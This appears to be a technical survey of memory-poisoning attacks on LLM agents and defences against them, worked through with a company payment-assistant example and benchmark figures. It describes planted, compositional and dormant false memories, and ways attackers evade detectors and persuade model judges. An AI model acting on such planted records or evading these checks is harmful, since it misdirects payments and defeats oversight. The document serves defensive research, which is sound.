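More training can't solve the whole problem, because a false fact, like GhostWriter's email address, can read exactly like a true one. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checking a candidate memory against what the agent may store, what it may do and which addresses it may contact. The company assistant, for example, could check a supplier's bank account against the register before storing it.

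The agent's own rules about what to save strongly affected how much false content it stored. OpenClaw and Hermes ran the same model, but OpenClaw stored 8% of the false facts and Hermes stored 65%. For false records of past tasks, the rates were 32% and 73%. Saving less is a crude defence, but it kept most of the false facts out of OpenClaw's memory, while no detector caught as many as half of the weak-signal attacks.

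OpenClaw stored 68% of conditional commands, which take effect when the user gives a common reply such as "yes", compared with 18% of direct commands. Rates in deployed products could be higher, because the benchmark labelled the planted emails, chat messages and web pages as untrusted.

### Harm in one record, in several, or later

Gao and colleagues' benchmark is the most useful for comparing defences because it tests many of them on the same 1,227 cases. Of these, 353 are single-record attacks, such as a false address for a company server. Another 253 are compositional attacks, which spread the harm over several records. The remaining 621 use dormant records.

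The researchers ran every case with and without the attacker's records. In both runs, the system retrieved the three records that shared the most words with a later task, and the model answered from them. The corruption rate is the share of runs with the attacker's records in which the answer matched the attacker's target. A simple word-matching program marked the answers. It agreed with human annotators on 98% of the clearly clean or poisoned answers, but it also classed some ambiguous answers as poisoned.

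The percentages below are corruption rates averaged over ten models and three types of memory store. All the defences act at the write except source weighting, which acts at retrieval, and the combined defence, which acts at both.

| Defence | Method | Single-record | Compositional | Dormant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stores everything | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 |
| Consistency check | Compares the candidate with trusted memories | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 |
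| Model judge | Asks a small language model whether storing it is safe | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Memory sanitisation | Removes suspicious wording and scores the remaining risk | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 | 27.3 |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text as prompt injection or harmless | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 | 27.7 |
| EraseAndCheck | Deletes suspicious parts and checks the rest | 10.8 | 30.5 | 36.1 | 27.7 |
| SmoothLLM | Judges six slightly altered copies | 9.2 | 31.4 | 37.6 | 28.1 |
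| Enhanced perplexity filter | Combines unusual wording with novelty and source | 20.7 | 28.1 | 37.0 | 30.5 |
| Input moderation | Screens for attempts to steer memory | 14.7 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 30.8 |
| Novelty filter | Flags words and details new to the store | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 | 43.4 |
| Source weighting | Ranks records from less trusted sources lower | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds surprising | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
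| Combined | Consistency check, novelty filter and source weighting | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 |

The perplexity filter lowered accuracy on clean tasks from 94% to 61% and barely reduced overall corruption. This is because ordinary technical notes, full of web addresses and settings, can be harder for a language model to predict than a fluent lie.

Source weighting multiplies a record's relevance by a trust factor, from 1.0 for the original background to 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. It worked well against compositional attacks because they need all their pieces in the search results, so pushing out one piece can be enough to stop them. A single-record or dormant attack needs only one of the three results, and a record that closely matches the task can keep its place despite the lower weight.

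The combined defence was the best against every kind of attack, but its parts often caught the same compositional attacks. The corruption rate on these attacks was 11.6%, compared with the roughly 3% expected from the parts' separate results if they had acted independently.

Its 3.9% on single-record attacks may be about as low as this measure can go. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues rejected every write, and 3.7% of answers still matched the attacker's target by chance or through marking errors. With every write rejected, the agents also completed only 2.2% of tasks that depended on a legitimate update. The other defences rejected some legitimate memories too, because the researchers set adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of them.

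### Two records that matter only together

Gao and colleagues also measured how much each retrieved record contributed to a bad answer. They scored how closely the answer matched the attacker's target, removed a record from the search results and ran the task again. The fall in the score is that record's influence, Δ. For two records, they removed both and calculated the interaction:

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

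where Δ₁₂ is the fall in the score when both are missing.

Suppose one note in the company assistant's memory states that urgent payments to a supplier should go to its second account, and another gives that account's number. The assistant pays the attacker only if it has both notes, so the score is 1 with both and 0 otherwise. Removing either note alone lowers the score by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. The interaction is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

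Two other arrangements help to interpret that number:

| How the notes work | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Δ₁₂ | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each contributes half, whether or not the other is present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is positive when the records depend on each other and negative when one can replace the other. In the compositional cases, removing the planted group lowered the score by 0.478 on average, and the average interaction was 0.176. The two figures would have been equal if every case had consisted of two records that worked only together. The attacks in the benchmark therefore seem to be mixed, with some fragments having an effect on their own.

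In the worked example, removing either note stops the attack completely, although Gao and colleagues argue that removing a single record is insufficient for analysing compositional attacks, because each record may not look very harmful alone. An attack that needs every fragment gives the defender several chances to stop it. Suppose a weak filter has a 30% chance of blocking each of three necessary fragments, independently. All three get through with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so the filter stops roughly two-thirds of the attacks.

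This may help explain why filters that examine one record at a time did so well against compositional attacks, which are designed to evade them. The novelty filter cut the corruption rate from 51.7% to 20.4% for compositional attacks, but only from 45.4% to 41.1% for single-record attacks.

### Is the write too early to judge?

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that write-time checks are structurally unable to detect harm that arises from a later combination of entries or a later situation. They argue that such checks must either admit the plausible entries or block so much that memory becomes useless. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because write-time checks still prevented more than half of the corruption in the harder attacks.

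| Share of corruption removed | Single-record | Compositional | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 89% | 56% | 64% |
| Model judge | 73% | 57% | 75% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 4% | 67% | 6% |

The consistency check's results fit the researchers' interpretation fairly well, since it did much better on single-record attacks. The model judge's results do not, because it removed a slightly larger share of the corruption from dormant attacks than from single-record ones. More corruption remained after dormant attacks (19.2% against 12.1%), but they had also started from a much higher rate.

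Dormant harm can be visible in the text long before it takes effect. The researchers give the example of an instruction to send a copy of each month-end report to an outside address. Nothing happens until the end of the month, but a judge can read the instruction on the day it arrives. The judge in the benchmark was told to look for hidden routing changes, and this instruction is one.

The dormant records also had some influence on answers in ordinary situations. Their average influence there was 0.172, compared with 0.414 in the situation meant to trigger them. Trying a candidate memory on a few test tasks before storing it might therefore expose some of these records, although the benchmark did not include such a check.

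Other dormant records would be harder to catch. A note about which account to use if a supplier's main account is frozen could be sensible. It contains no strange instruction and may not contradict anything in the store, so the check would need to verify the account number, as it would for any other plausible fact.

The claim that write-time checks can't recognise a compositional attack is more convincing for the first fragment than for the last, because by the last fragment the information needed to recognise the attack has arrived. In the benchmark, the fragments entered in order, and the defences could use the records already in memory. But the consistency check compared the new record with one old record at a time, and the judge received only a shortened summary of the store. These results don't rule out that a check could catch the attack by reading the new fragment together with the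 earlier ones.

The company assistant could not check every combination of records, because in a store of 100,000, a new record can form a group of three with about five billion different pairs. But it could fetch the ten records most similar to the new one, as Mem0 already does when it updates its memory, and have a judge read all eleven together. This might catch many compositional attacks, because fragments that are retrieved for the same question will often resemble each other. It would miss fragments whose wording has little in common.

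Source weighting, the only defence in the benchmark that acts purely at retrieval, beat the consistency check only on compositional attacks. But source weighting didn't check whether a record made sense for the current question, so its poor results on other attacks don't show what a better retrieval-time check could achieve.

Its success on compositional attacks may also depend on the system retrieving only three records. Without a defence, compositional corruption rose sharply as the system retrieved more records, most steeply from around two. The company assistant retrieves ten, which can more easily include a complete set of fragments even if their source lowers their rank.

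The search method can matter just as much. In a separate test without defences, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-5 with Mem0 and 500 background memories. Vector search alone gave a compositional corruption rate of 8%, and adding keyword search raised it to 41%. *Semantic Chameleon* found the opposite effect for planted documents, but keyword search is not a dependable defence against attacks spread over several records.

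The selection of cases also affects the comparison. Human reviewers rejected 1,007 of 2,575 candidates. Most of these were single-record attacks, many of them too explicit or too easy to detect at the write. Leaving them out made the single-record category harder for the defences, so the gap between single-record attacks and the other two kinds might be wider on an unfiltered set than in the table.

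Reviewers marked another 726 candidates for major repairs. Most of these were compositional attacks whose pieces looked plausible separately but often failed to mislead the agent together. It is evidently hard to write pieces that look innocent enough to store and still work in combination. Attackers could test and repair their pieces as the researchers did, but those who don't would probably do worse than the benchmark suggests.

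The tests used the same fixed set of attacks against every defence, and nobody rewrote an attack after a filter blocked it. When Pulipaka and colleagues let the attacker adapt to a prompt defence, the share of false memories that Kimi-K2.6 stored rose tenfold. The model judge's 19.2% failure rate on dormant attacks is therefore best read as applying to an attacker who has not studied the judge.

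## What can a check at retrieval or before an action see that an earlier one cannot?

Suppose the company assistant's memory holds a note giving a new bank account for a supplier. The note came from a forged email three weeks ago, and the write-time check passed it because it read like a genuine notice. Now an employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's March invoice. The search returns ten records: three older invoices with the old account number, the planted note, and six records about deliveries and contacts.

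A check at retrieval or before an action can use the question and the whole batch of retrieved records. Once the assistant proposes a transfer, the check can also use its amount and destination.

A filter that used this information perfectly would stop most poisoning. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records from the search results, 96% of the bad answers became correct for single-record attacks, 89% for compositional attacks and 92% for dormant records. However, the researchers already knew which records to remove, while a real filter would have to identify them.

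A check at retrieval or before an action often has less information than the write-time check had. For example, if an agent copies an account number from an email into a note, the email's sender, its exact wording and the rest of the thread are gone unless the system recorded them too.

### Comparing where each memory leads

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, start from the idea that a planted record can look harmless and still lead the agent to an unusual conclusion. Their defence works as follows:

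1. The search returns K related memories (four in most of the tests).
2. For each memory separately, the agent's model explains how that memory bears on the question.
3. The system reduces each explanation to a path of linked facts, such as supplier → uses account → receives payment.
4. It scores how far each path departs from the others, and drops any memory whose score is above a threshold.
5. It saves the rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

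In the example, three paths lead to the old account and one to the new, so the system would probably drop the planted note. It would probably also drop a genuine notice on the day the supplier changed banks.

*A-MemGuard* reports in its abstract that its defence cuts attack success by over 95%. The table shows where that figure comes from, using the AgentPoison attack and two search methods, DPR and REALM. All figures are percentages, given first without the defence and then with it.

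| Task | Model and search method | Success at the retrieval stage | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100 → 2 | 100 → 36 |
| Hospital records | Llama 8B, DPR | 100 → 2 | 100 → 36 |
| Hospital records | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100 → 2 | 100 → 13 |
| Hospital records | Llama 8B, REALM | 100 → 0 | 100 → 6 |
| General questions | GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 20 → 2 | 36 → 23 |
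| General questions | Llama 8B, DPR | 38 → 0 | 48 → 43 |
| General questions | GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 25 → 6 | 28 → 18 |
| General questions | Llama 8B, REALM | 32 → 18 | 54 → 34 |

The headline result is for the retrieval stage on hospital records. The defence cut the success of the whole attack by between 11% and 94%. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, because even without a defence, the whole attack "succeeded" more often than its retrieval stage did on the general questions. The defence also cut the success of MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries, from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and 23% with Llama.

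The defence worked better when it compared more memories. In one hospital set-up, raising K from two to eight cut the success rate of the whole attack from 42% to 4%. The defence requires at least one extra explanation per memory, which would mean at least 20,000 a day for the company assistant. Changes in accuracy on ordinary hospital tasks ranged from a drop of 12 percentage points to a gain of 1.

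### Who wrote the records, and when

An attacker who plants several records for the same question often writes them in one sitting. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for signs of this in the records' metadata and ignore the text at first. For a batch of k records, they calculate three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the share of pairs written within a set time of each other
- 1 − (number of different writers)/k
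- the largest share of records with the same context tag, such as a session name

In the worked example, the batch contains four records (k = 4). One writer added three of them within four seconds in the same session, and the fourth is an old encyclopedia entry. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so the timing score is 0.50. The batch has two writers, so the writer score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. The shared session gives a session score of 0.75. A formula fitted to labelled examples combines these into an overall score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the batch without calling a language model.

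If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each record, and the system takes the highest probability of "malicious" in the batch, M. The threshold for M comes from a method called split-conformal calibration. The designers run the judge on N clean batches and set the threshold near the top of the resulting scores. If a new clean batch comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it will seldom land above the threshold. The guarantee is

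Pr(M > threshold | clean batch) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1).

With α = 0.05 and N = 30 calibration batches, the bound is 0.05 + 1/31, or about 8.2%. With 200 batches it would be about 5.5%.

This guarantee assumes that future clean batches resemble the calibration batches, so it can fail when the company takes on new suppliers or changes its email template. It also holds only on average, so one department could have far more false alarms than another. The formula covers only the judge. The metadata detector has its own threshold, which about 5% of clean batches exceed, so the whole system could flag up to about 13% of clean batches.

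The measured false-positive rate was 9.6%. Deshmukh and Das describe the system in their abstract as within the 8.2% bound, but the figures in the presentation are above it. The rate varied across the 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset, and exceeded 10% in 23 of them. Each combination had only 30 clean batches, though, so a single false alarm changes its rate by more than three percentage points.

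MemShield caught 99% of the poisoned batches, but so did the metadata detector alone. The judge alone caught 38%, or none when it used Mistral-7B. That model gave nearly every record a probability close to 1, so the calibrated threshold also rose close to 1.

The reported 68% reduction in judge calls depends on how much of the traffic is poisoned. Two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the metadata detector caught almost all of those without the judge. In the published algorithm, every batch that passes the metadata detector goes to the judge, so a company with mostly clean traffic would avoid very few judge calls.

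Some legitimate batches also look coordinated. The company's nightly refresh writes all its new document chunks within a short time, and ten chunks of one contract share a writer and a context. Calibrating on such batches would raise the threshold and make real coordination harder to detect. The method can't detect the single note in the running example, because it needs at least two planted records in the batch.

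### Trust scores that fade

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, the January 2026 study on clinical data, tests a defence that gives each proposed memory a trust score at the write and uses it again at the read. When the agent proposes a memory, a guard model rates the safety and relevance of the code behind it, and further checks raise or lower the score. The system stores the memory if the score is high enough. At retrieval, it reduces the score according to the memory's age, drops memories below a threshold, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust together.

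The researchers sent 101 poisoned queries through the system with two different models. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the 23 candidate memories scored above 0.4. The defence rejected them all, including harmless ones, which kept the memory free of poisoned entries only by leaving it empty.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the check scored 151 candidates. It rejected 69, all scoring 0.4 or lower, and accepted 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of the 82 accepted, 54 were poisoned, and a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them.

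Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped. In the Gemini run, no candidate scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range gives the same result. The score measured how confident the guard was, and an attacker can make it confident by supplying a plausible justification. The planted entries even contained a marker word that the study lists among its input filter's keywords. Part of the score also came from comparing answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital wouldn't have.

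The study doesn't show that decay helps. If trust halves every 90 days, a planted record with a score of 1.0 falls below 0.5 after three months, but so does every genuine record of the same age and score. Until then, the agent can keep using the planted record. Decay also favours the newest record, which in the running example is the forged one.

### One answer per passage

Another family of defences stops the retrieved passages from influencing each other. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced the best-known version, RobustRAG. It splits the retrieved passages into small groups, often of one passage each, and has the model answer the question from each group alone. If a group has nothing relevant, the model should reply that it doesn't know, and the system drops that group and combines the remaining answers.

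One way to combine the answers is to keep the keywords that enough of them share. Another is to build a joint answer one token at a time. The system pools the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token and accepts the top token only if it is far enough ahead of the runner-up.

Isolation lets the designers prove that, for some questions, an attacker who controls at most k′ of the k passages cannot change the outcome. If each group holds one passage, at most k′ of the separate answers can be bad, whatever the planted text contains. The designers can then test whether any set of k′ bad answers could change the outcome. If none could, the system is certified for that question.

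For the March invoice, the three old invoices give the old account number, the planted note gives the new one, and the other six records give no answer, so the old number wins three to one. But the attacker only has to outnumber the three genuine records that answer the question, not all nine. Many facts in an agent's memory appear in just one record, and if that record is false, it wins because no other record contradicts it.

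This may explain why attacks that plant one document can still work. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) replayed such an attack, called MONOLOGUE, against a RobustRAG-style defence. It succeeded for 43%, 39% and 20% of the targets in three question sets.

Isolation should hinder compositional poisoning, because no single run of the model reads all the fragments. It also hinders legitimate questions that need several documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) notes that RobustRAG performs poorly on complex tasks even without an attack, since a vote over keywords or tokens loses much of the meaning. ReliabilityRAG's method looks for a large set of documents that agree with each other, and gives more weight to documents that seem more reliable. This weighting could favour the company's register over an email.

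### Which records may bear on the question

Voting treats all the retrieved records as candidates. PLACE, the system in Hu, Shuai and Chien's *Memory, Know Your Place* (2026), first uses fixed rules to decide which records are eligible. The rules cover whom or what a record concerns, which property it describes, where and when it applies, and whether a newer record has replaced it. Only eligible records reach the model, however similar the others are to the question.

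The researchers tested for unwanted influence with 48 pairs of histories. Each pair had the same question and eligible records and differed only in irrelevant history, so a different answer meant that irrelevant memory had affected it. With correct memories but ordinary retrieval, answers differed in six pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model and four for a 3-billion-parameter model. With the eligibility rules, they differed in none. The average answer score with the rules fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for the larger model and rose from 0.62 to 0.65 for the smaller one.

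The rules can't repair a bad store. When Mem0 wrote to the store in its usual way, the contents often didn't match the true current state, and the rules alone never produced a run that was correct from storage to answer. PLACE needed its separate write-side controls to produce correct runs. The tests gave the system a trusted interpretation of each question and update and included no attacker.

For the March invoice, PLACE could exclude notes about other suppliers and account numbers that the company had properly retired. The planted note would remain eligible because it concerns the right supplier and property and appears to be current. If the system accepted it as a valid update, the rules would exclude the genuine old number instead.

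### Looking for a pattern in the tool calls

A monitor could watch the agent's actions instead of checking the records. An agent that leaks data because of a poisoned memory must first read the memory and then send the data. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested whether a monitor can detect the attack from that order of tool calls.

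A check at retrieval or before an action can see that the agent has read the planted text, but only if the log records that read. When the agent could get the text only through a logged tool call, all 289 successful attacks in the main comparison contained a read before the harmful action. When the surrounding software inserts memories into the prompt automatically, the log contains no such read. In a version of MINJA, the log contained a read of the poisoned record in 80 of 80 successful attacks with tool-based memory and in none of 141 with automatic insertion. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt, so its reads would also be missing from the log. Software that logs its own retrievals as events would close this gap.

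The larger problem is that harmless work follows the same pattern. An assistant also reads and then sends when it looks up a deadline and emails the team. In 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the detector flagged 25% when using memory was optional and 58% when the instructions required it. Even at the lower rate, if 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of alarms would come from attacks.

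Raising the alarm only for outside recipients still produces many false alarms. Leong tested this on 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors. A rule based on the recipient alone flagged all 129, and a rule requiring both the pattern and an outside recipient flagged 58. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter before a check on the recipient, but Leong has withdrawn that advice.

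### Reading a record is not permission to act on it

The tool log shows that the agent used memory before acting, but not whether the memory was good enough for that action. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit check for this. It keeps a graph of where each record came from and computes the record's trust value by multiplying several factors, including the reliability of its source and of the agent that wrote it. The required value is 0.30 for an answer, 0.85 for a high-risk action and 0.60 for any other action.

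Suppose the note about the new account has a source factor of 0.6 because it came by email, and two other factors of 0.9 each. Its trust is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.49. That is enough for the assistant to mention the note when an employee asks for news from the supplier, but it must ask someone before making a payment based on the note. If the graph already marks a source as untrusted, revoked or private, a separate rule blocks any high-risk action that relies on it.

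The rule compares the 0.85 threshold with the trust of only the most trusted supporting record, so an old invoice with a trust of 0.9 could satisfy it for a payment whose account number came from the email, provided the email's source had not already been marked. For payments, the gate should test the record that supplied the account number. The same threshold should probably apply to bank details in answers, since an employee may make the transfer by hand.

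MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 73% of 2,700 synthetic tasks. Its success rate, which also gives credit for safe interventions, was 95%. The tasks supplied the trust and risk labels, so these figures don't measure how well a company could assign them.

*MemLineage* (2026) applies a stricter rule that blocks a sensitive action if any record in the supporting context is closely derived from outside content. This would stop the forged account number from being used, but invoices also come from outside, so the company would need a way to approve legitimate invoices.

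In *PerMIT* (2026), the agent may read untrusted records, but those records carry no authority to act. A person can confirm a value after seeing exactly what it is, and the system then makes a separate, authorised copy. Later edits to the original record don't affect the copy, which avoids the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Under stated assumptions, *PerMIT* proves that untrusted records can't authorise an action, whatever the agent or the attacker does. The proof doesn't establish that a confirmed value is correct. If the value is a supplier's account number, for example, a call to a phone number already on file might reveal whether the account belongs to the supplier.

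A check before an action must compare the agent's memory with a separate record. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studied memories that had acquired false permissions without an attacker, in procurement, finance and cybersecurity. With the false memory, the agent took an unauthorised action in 99% of trials. When the researchers substituted a correct memory and repeated the same requests, it did so once in 390 trials. The agent was acting sensibly on the evidence it had, so better judgement would not have solved the problem. Comparing the memory with an independent ledger of who had permitted what could have detected the errors before the agent acted.

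A check before a payment can compare the account with the supplier register. This catches a forged account even if every earlier check missed it, but only if the assistant can't update the register from its own notes.

### When the attacker supplies the majority

A-MemGuard and RobustRAG both depend on benign records outnumbering planted ones. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is benign, but the vote takes place among the retrieved records, where planted ones can still be the majority. In the company assistant, ten records come up for each question, so an attacker would need only six planted records among them.

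A false majority could also corrupt the lessons A-MemGuard saves. The system records any reasoning that departs from the consensus as a mistake to avoid, so it would record the sound reasoning as a mistake and might later steer the agent away from it.

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested an attack with twice as many planted passages as genuine ones. The attackers made the planted passages as different from each other as possible to evade RAGDefender, the defence the paper proposes. The attack succeeded 76% of the time against RobustRAG, but as little as 5% of the time against RAGDefender. Retrieving more passages gives genuine ones a better chance, but *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites a test in which 41% of attacks still succeeded when 50 passages were retrieved.

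Attackers who knew MemShield's method lowered its detection rate to 87% by spreading their writes over time, to 73% by using a different writer for each record, and to 47% by evading all three metadata signals at once. These attackers still had to use the real channels. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which relies on similar metadata, acknowledges that it has not tested an attacker who forges the records of writer and source.

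The other results are less informative about a determined attacker. The main tests of A-MemGuard used existing attacks, and *Logic Hijacking of RAG* replayed its attacks without adapting them to the defence. Leong tried four ways of disguising the destination, but none of the 1,016 attempts produced a successful attack, so the detector had nothing to catch or miss.

### Judges that read the poison

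A model that inspects a record has to read the attacker's text, which may persuade it to trust the record. In one study, the guard gave 54 poisoned memories perfect trust scores. The guard and the agent ran on the same model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the other. Processing each passage in a separate run doesn't remove this risk. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that each run in RobustRAG still reads the raw passage.

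Cordon-MAS converts passages into structured claims before any agent can act on them. For the planted note, the claim might have fields for the supplier, the account number and the source. This would leave out instructions and persuasive phrasing but keep the false account number. MemShield's metadata detector does not read the text, and a register lookup needs only the account number.

### The poison is still in the store

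A record dropped from one batch stays in the store, so the planted note can be retrieved again tomorrow for a different question, alongside different records, and pass the check. A retrieval-time check could quarantine every record it flags, but with false-positive rates near 10%, the company would soon lose good records too. Sending flagged records for a closer look is safer, especially those flagged repeatedly.

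Meanwhile, the poison can spread. Yang and colleagues distinguish between persistence, when a later search returns the original poisoned record, and propagation, when the search returns a copy that the agent wrote in a later session. For example, even if the action-time check blocks the payment to the new account, the assistant might end the session by saving a summary that says the supplier has changed banks and the March payment is waiting for approval. The false account number would then be in a second record, written by the assistant, and deleting the original note would not remove it.

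## When should an old verdict expire, and what should trigger a new scan?

The forged note about a supplier's bank account passed its write-time check three weeks ago. If the store saved that verdict, the assistant can skip the check whenever it retrieves the note, which saves work but lets the note through every time. Ding and colleagues observe that stale memories can override fresh observations because nothing marks them as expired, and an old "safe" label has the same problem.

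A saved verdict is a cached value, which is a result that a program keeps to avoid computing it again. The usual way to manage a cache is to record what each result depended on and discard the result when any of those things changes.

### What a verdict depends on

When a check reads one record by itself, the verdict depends on four things:

verdict = C(h, d, p, s)

The store can save four values with each verdict: the hash of the record's text, the checker's version, the company's policy on what the store may hold, and the source's standing, such as trusted, unknown or blocked. It can then reuse the verdict only while all four are unchanged.

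| What changes | Verdicts to discard | In the company assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A record's text | The one on that record | A document chunk, after an evening edit |
| The checker | Potentially all | 100,000 |
| The policy | Those on records that the changed rule covers | Every record with bank details, if the company tightens its rule on them |
| The source's standing | Those on records from that source, or derived from it | Everything from a supplier whose email account an intruder has taken over |
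| A related record arrives | None, because the four values stay the same | The third of three notes that do harm together |
| The outside world changes | None, for the same reason | A supplier closes an account and tells nobody |

The nightly refresh copies every document again, but an unchanged chunk has the same hash and keeps its verdict. With fixed-size chunks, however, adding a sentence to the first page of a contract makes every later chunk start at a different word, so the whole contract needs new checks. Splitting documents at their headings would confine the change to one section.

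A new checker doesn't always cancel every old verdict. If the update only adds patterns to look for, the entries the old version blocked stay blocked, and only the entries it passed need another check. If the company saves the checker's scores and later lowers its blocking threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, it can apply the new threshold to those scores without running the checker again.

The last two rows are harder to handle. For related records, each arrival could cancel the verdicts on the ten records most similar to it, but 1,000 arrivals a day would then require 10,000 checks a day. For changes in the outside world, the only options are to limit the age of verdicts or to check a source that reflects those changes, such as the supplier register.

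A verdict that depended on the employee's question or on the other nine records in the batch shouldn't go into this cache, because both will probably be different next time. The company can cache the result of checking the record alone, and compare the record with the question and the batch on each query.

### How to learn that something has changed

The simplest method is a fixed lifetime, after which the verdict expires whether or not anything has changed. Google's Web Risk service, which tells other companies' software whether a web address is dangerous, works this way. According to Google Cloud, both "unsafe" and "safe" answers come with an expiry time, and the software may reuse them until then. With a lifetime of one day, no verdict is more than a day old, but a verdict can still be wrong because the content could have changed a minute after the check.

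A lease gives a stronger guarantee. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, designed it for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. The server sends each file with a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server must get the leaseholder's approval before anyone can change the file, and a leaseholder that approves discards its copy. If the leaseholder has crashed or can't be reached, the change waits until the lease runs out, so a crash can delay a change by a few seconds but can't make anyone read an outdated file.

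The term determines how much work the lease saves. With a term of zero, the computer has to ask the server at every read. With an unlimited term it never has to ask, but if the connection fails, it can go on using an outdated copy. In between, if a computer reads a file at random times at an average rate R, and the lease lasts for time t, the share of reads that require a message to the server is

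1 / (1 + Rt).

Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on their system. At that rate, a ten-second lease cut consistency traffic to 1/(1 + 8.64), or about 10%, of what it would have been with a check on every read. Longer leases would have reduced it only slightly more.

The company assistant reads its records far less often. It retrieves each one 0.2 times a day on average, so with a one-day term, 83% of retrievals would still need a renewal. Reducing that share to 10% would require a 45-day term. For a record that the assistant retrieves hourly, a one-day term reduces the share to 4%. The same formula applies to fixed lifetimes, so short lifetimes save work only on records that the assistant retrieves often.

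Gray and Cheriton recommend renewing all of a computer's leases together, which lowers the overhead per file. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues developed leases on whole groups of objects in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*. These leases cut the messages at servers by 40% in their simulation of web traffic. The company could similarly renew its trust in a supplier once a day instead of renewing each of that supplier's records separately.

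A lease works only if the source cooperates. The company's own document system could hold back an edit until the assistant has discarded its copy, but a public forum won't. The guarantee also doesn't cover participants that lie or break the protocol, so a lease from an attacker-controlled server gives no protection.

Notification is less work for the source, which only has to report each change. But messages can get lost, and to the store, a broken connection looks the same as a period without changes. Google's permission system, Zanzibar, handles this by including a marker in each batch of changes that shows how far the batch extends in time, so the recipient can resume from there after an interruption. Even a well-run internal network can deliver changes late. Lyerly, Pruett and colleagues (2025) report in *Skybridge* that delayed copying between Meta's data stores caused problems ranging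 from minor annoyances to product-breaking bugs.

The store can also validate a verdict at each read by comparing the four saved values with the current ones, much as epoch validation compares counters. For the assistant this means 20,000 comparisons a day, but each takes far less compute than having a model reread the record. The result is only as current as the values compared, so a hash of last night's copy won't show that somebody deleted the original this morning.

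With a revocation list, every verdict stands unless the record or its source is listed as bad. Chrome's Safe Browsing feature has long worked roughly this way. According to Google's *Local List Mode*, the browser keeps a local list of shortened hashes of dangerous addresses and contacts the server only if an address matches one of them.

This method fails if the danger passes before the list arrives. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Chrome's list updated every 30 to 60 minutes, while the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes. Even if Google detects a ten-minute site immediately, an hourly update has a one in six chance of arriving while the site is up, and a half-hourly update has a one in three chance. Google (2024) therefore added real-time checks to Chrome's standard protection.

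Poisoned records can last much longer. If a note stays in memory for three weeks, an hour is 0.2% of the time available to catch it, so a list of blocked sources that is updated hourly would be adequate for most records. But it would be too slow for an attack like MINJA, where the attacker can plant the record just before the victim's query.

### A check as fresh as the content

A verdict can be out of date as soon as the checker produces it if the checker consulted an old list. Google dealt with a similar problem in Zanzibar, its system for deciding who may open what in services such as Drive and Photos. The *Zanzibar* paper (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) calls it the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add confidential text. Bob must not see that text, but Google keeps copies of the access lists in data centres around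 the world, and a server that consults an old copy could let him in.

Consulting the very latest list every time would prevent this, but the servers would have to synchronise across the world for each check. Zanzibar uses a weaker rule:

1. When Charlie saves the text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar answers from the latest access data and returns a token containing the time.
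2. The document service stores the token with the new text, in a single step.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the token along with its question. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the access data that is at least as recent as the token.

Alice's change came before the token, so every copy Zanzibar may use includes it. Most checks can use data that is already nearby. Pang and colleagues report millions of checks per second, with more than 95% answered within ten milliseconds.

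The same thing could happen in the company assistant. An administrator blocks a supplier's hijacked email account at 10:00. At 10:05, the assistant processes a queued message from that account, but the write-time check uses a copy of the block list from 09:55 and passes the message. If each record carries the time it entered the store, the company can apply Zanzibar's rule and require the check to use a block list at least that recent.

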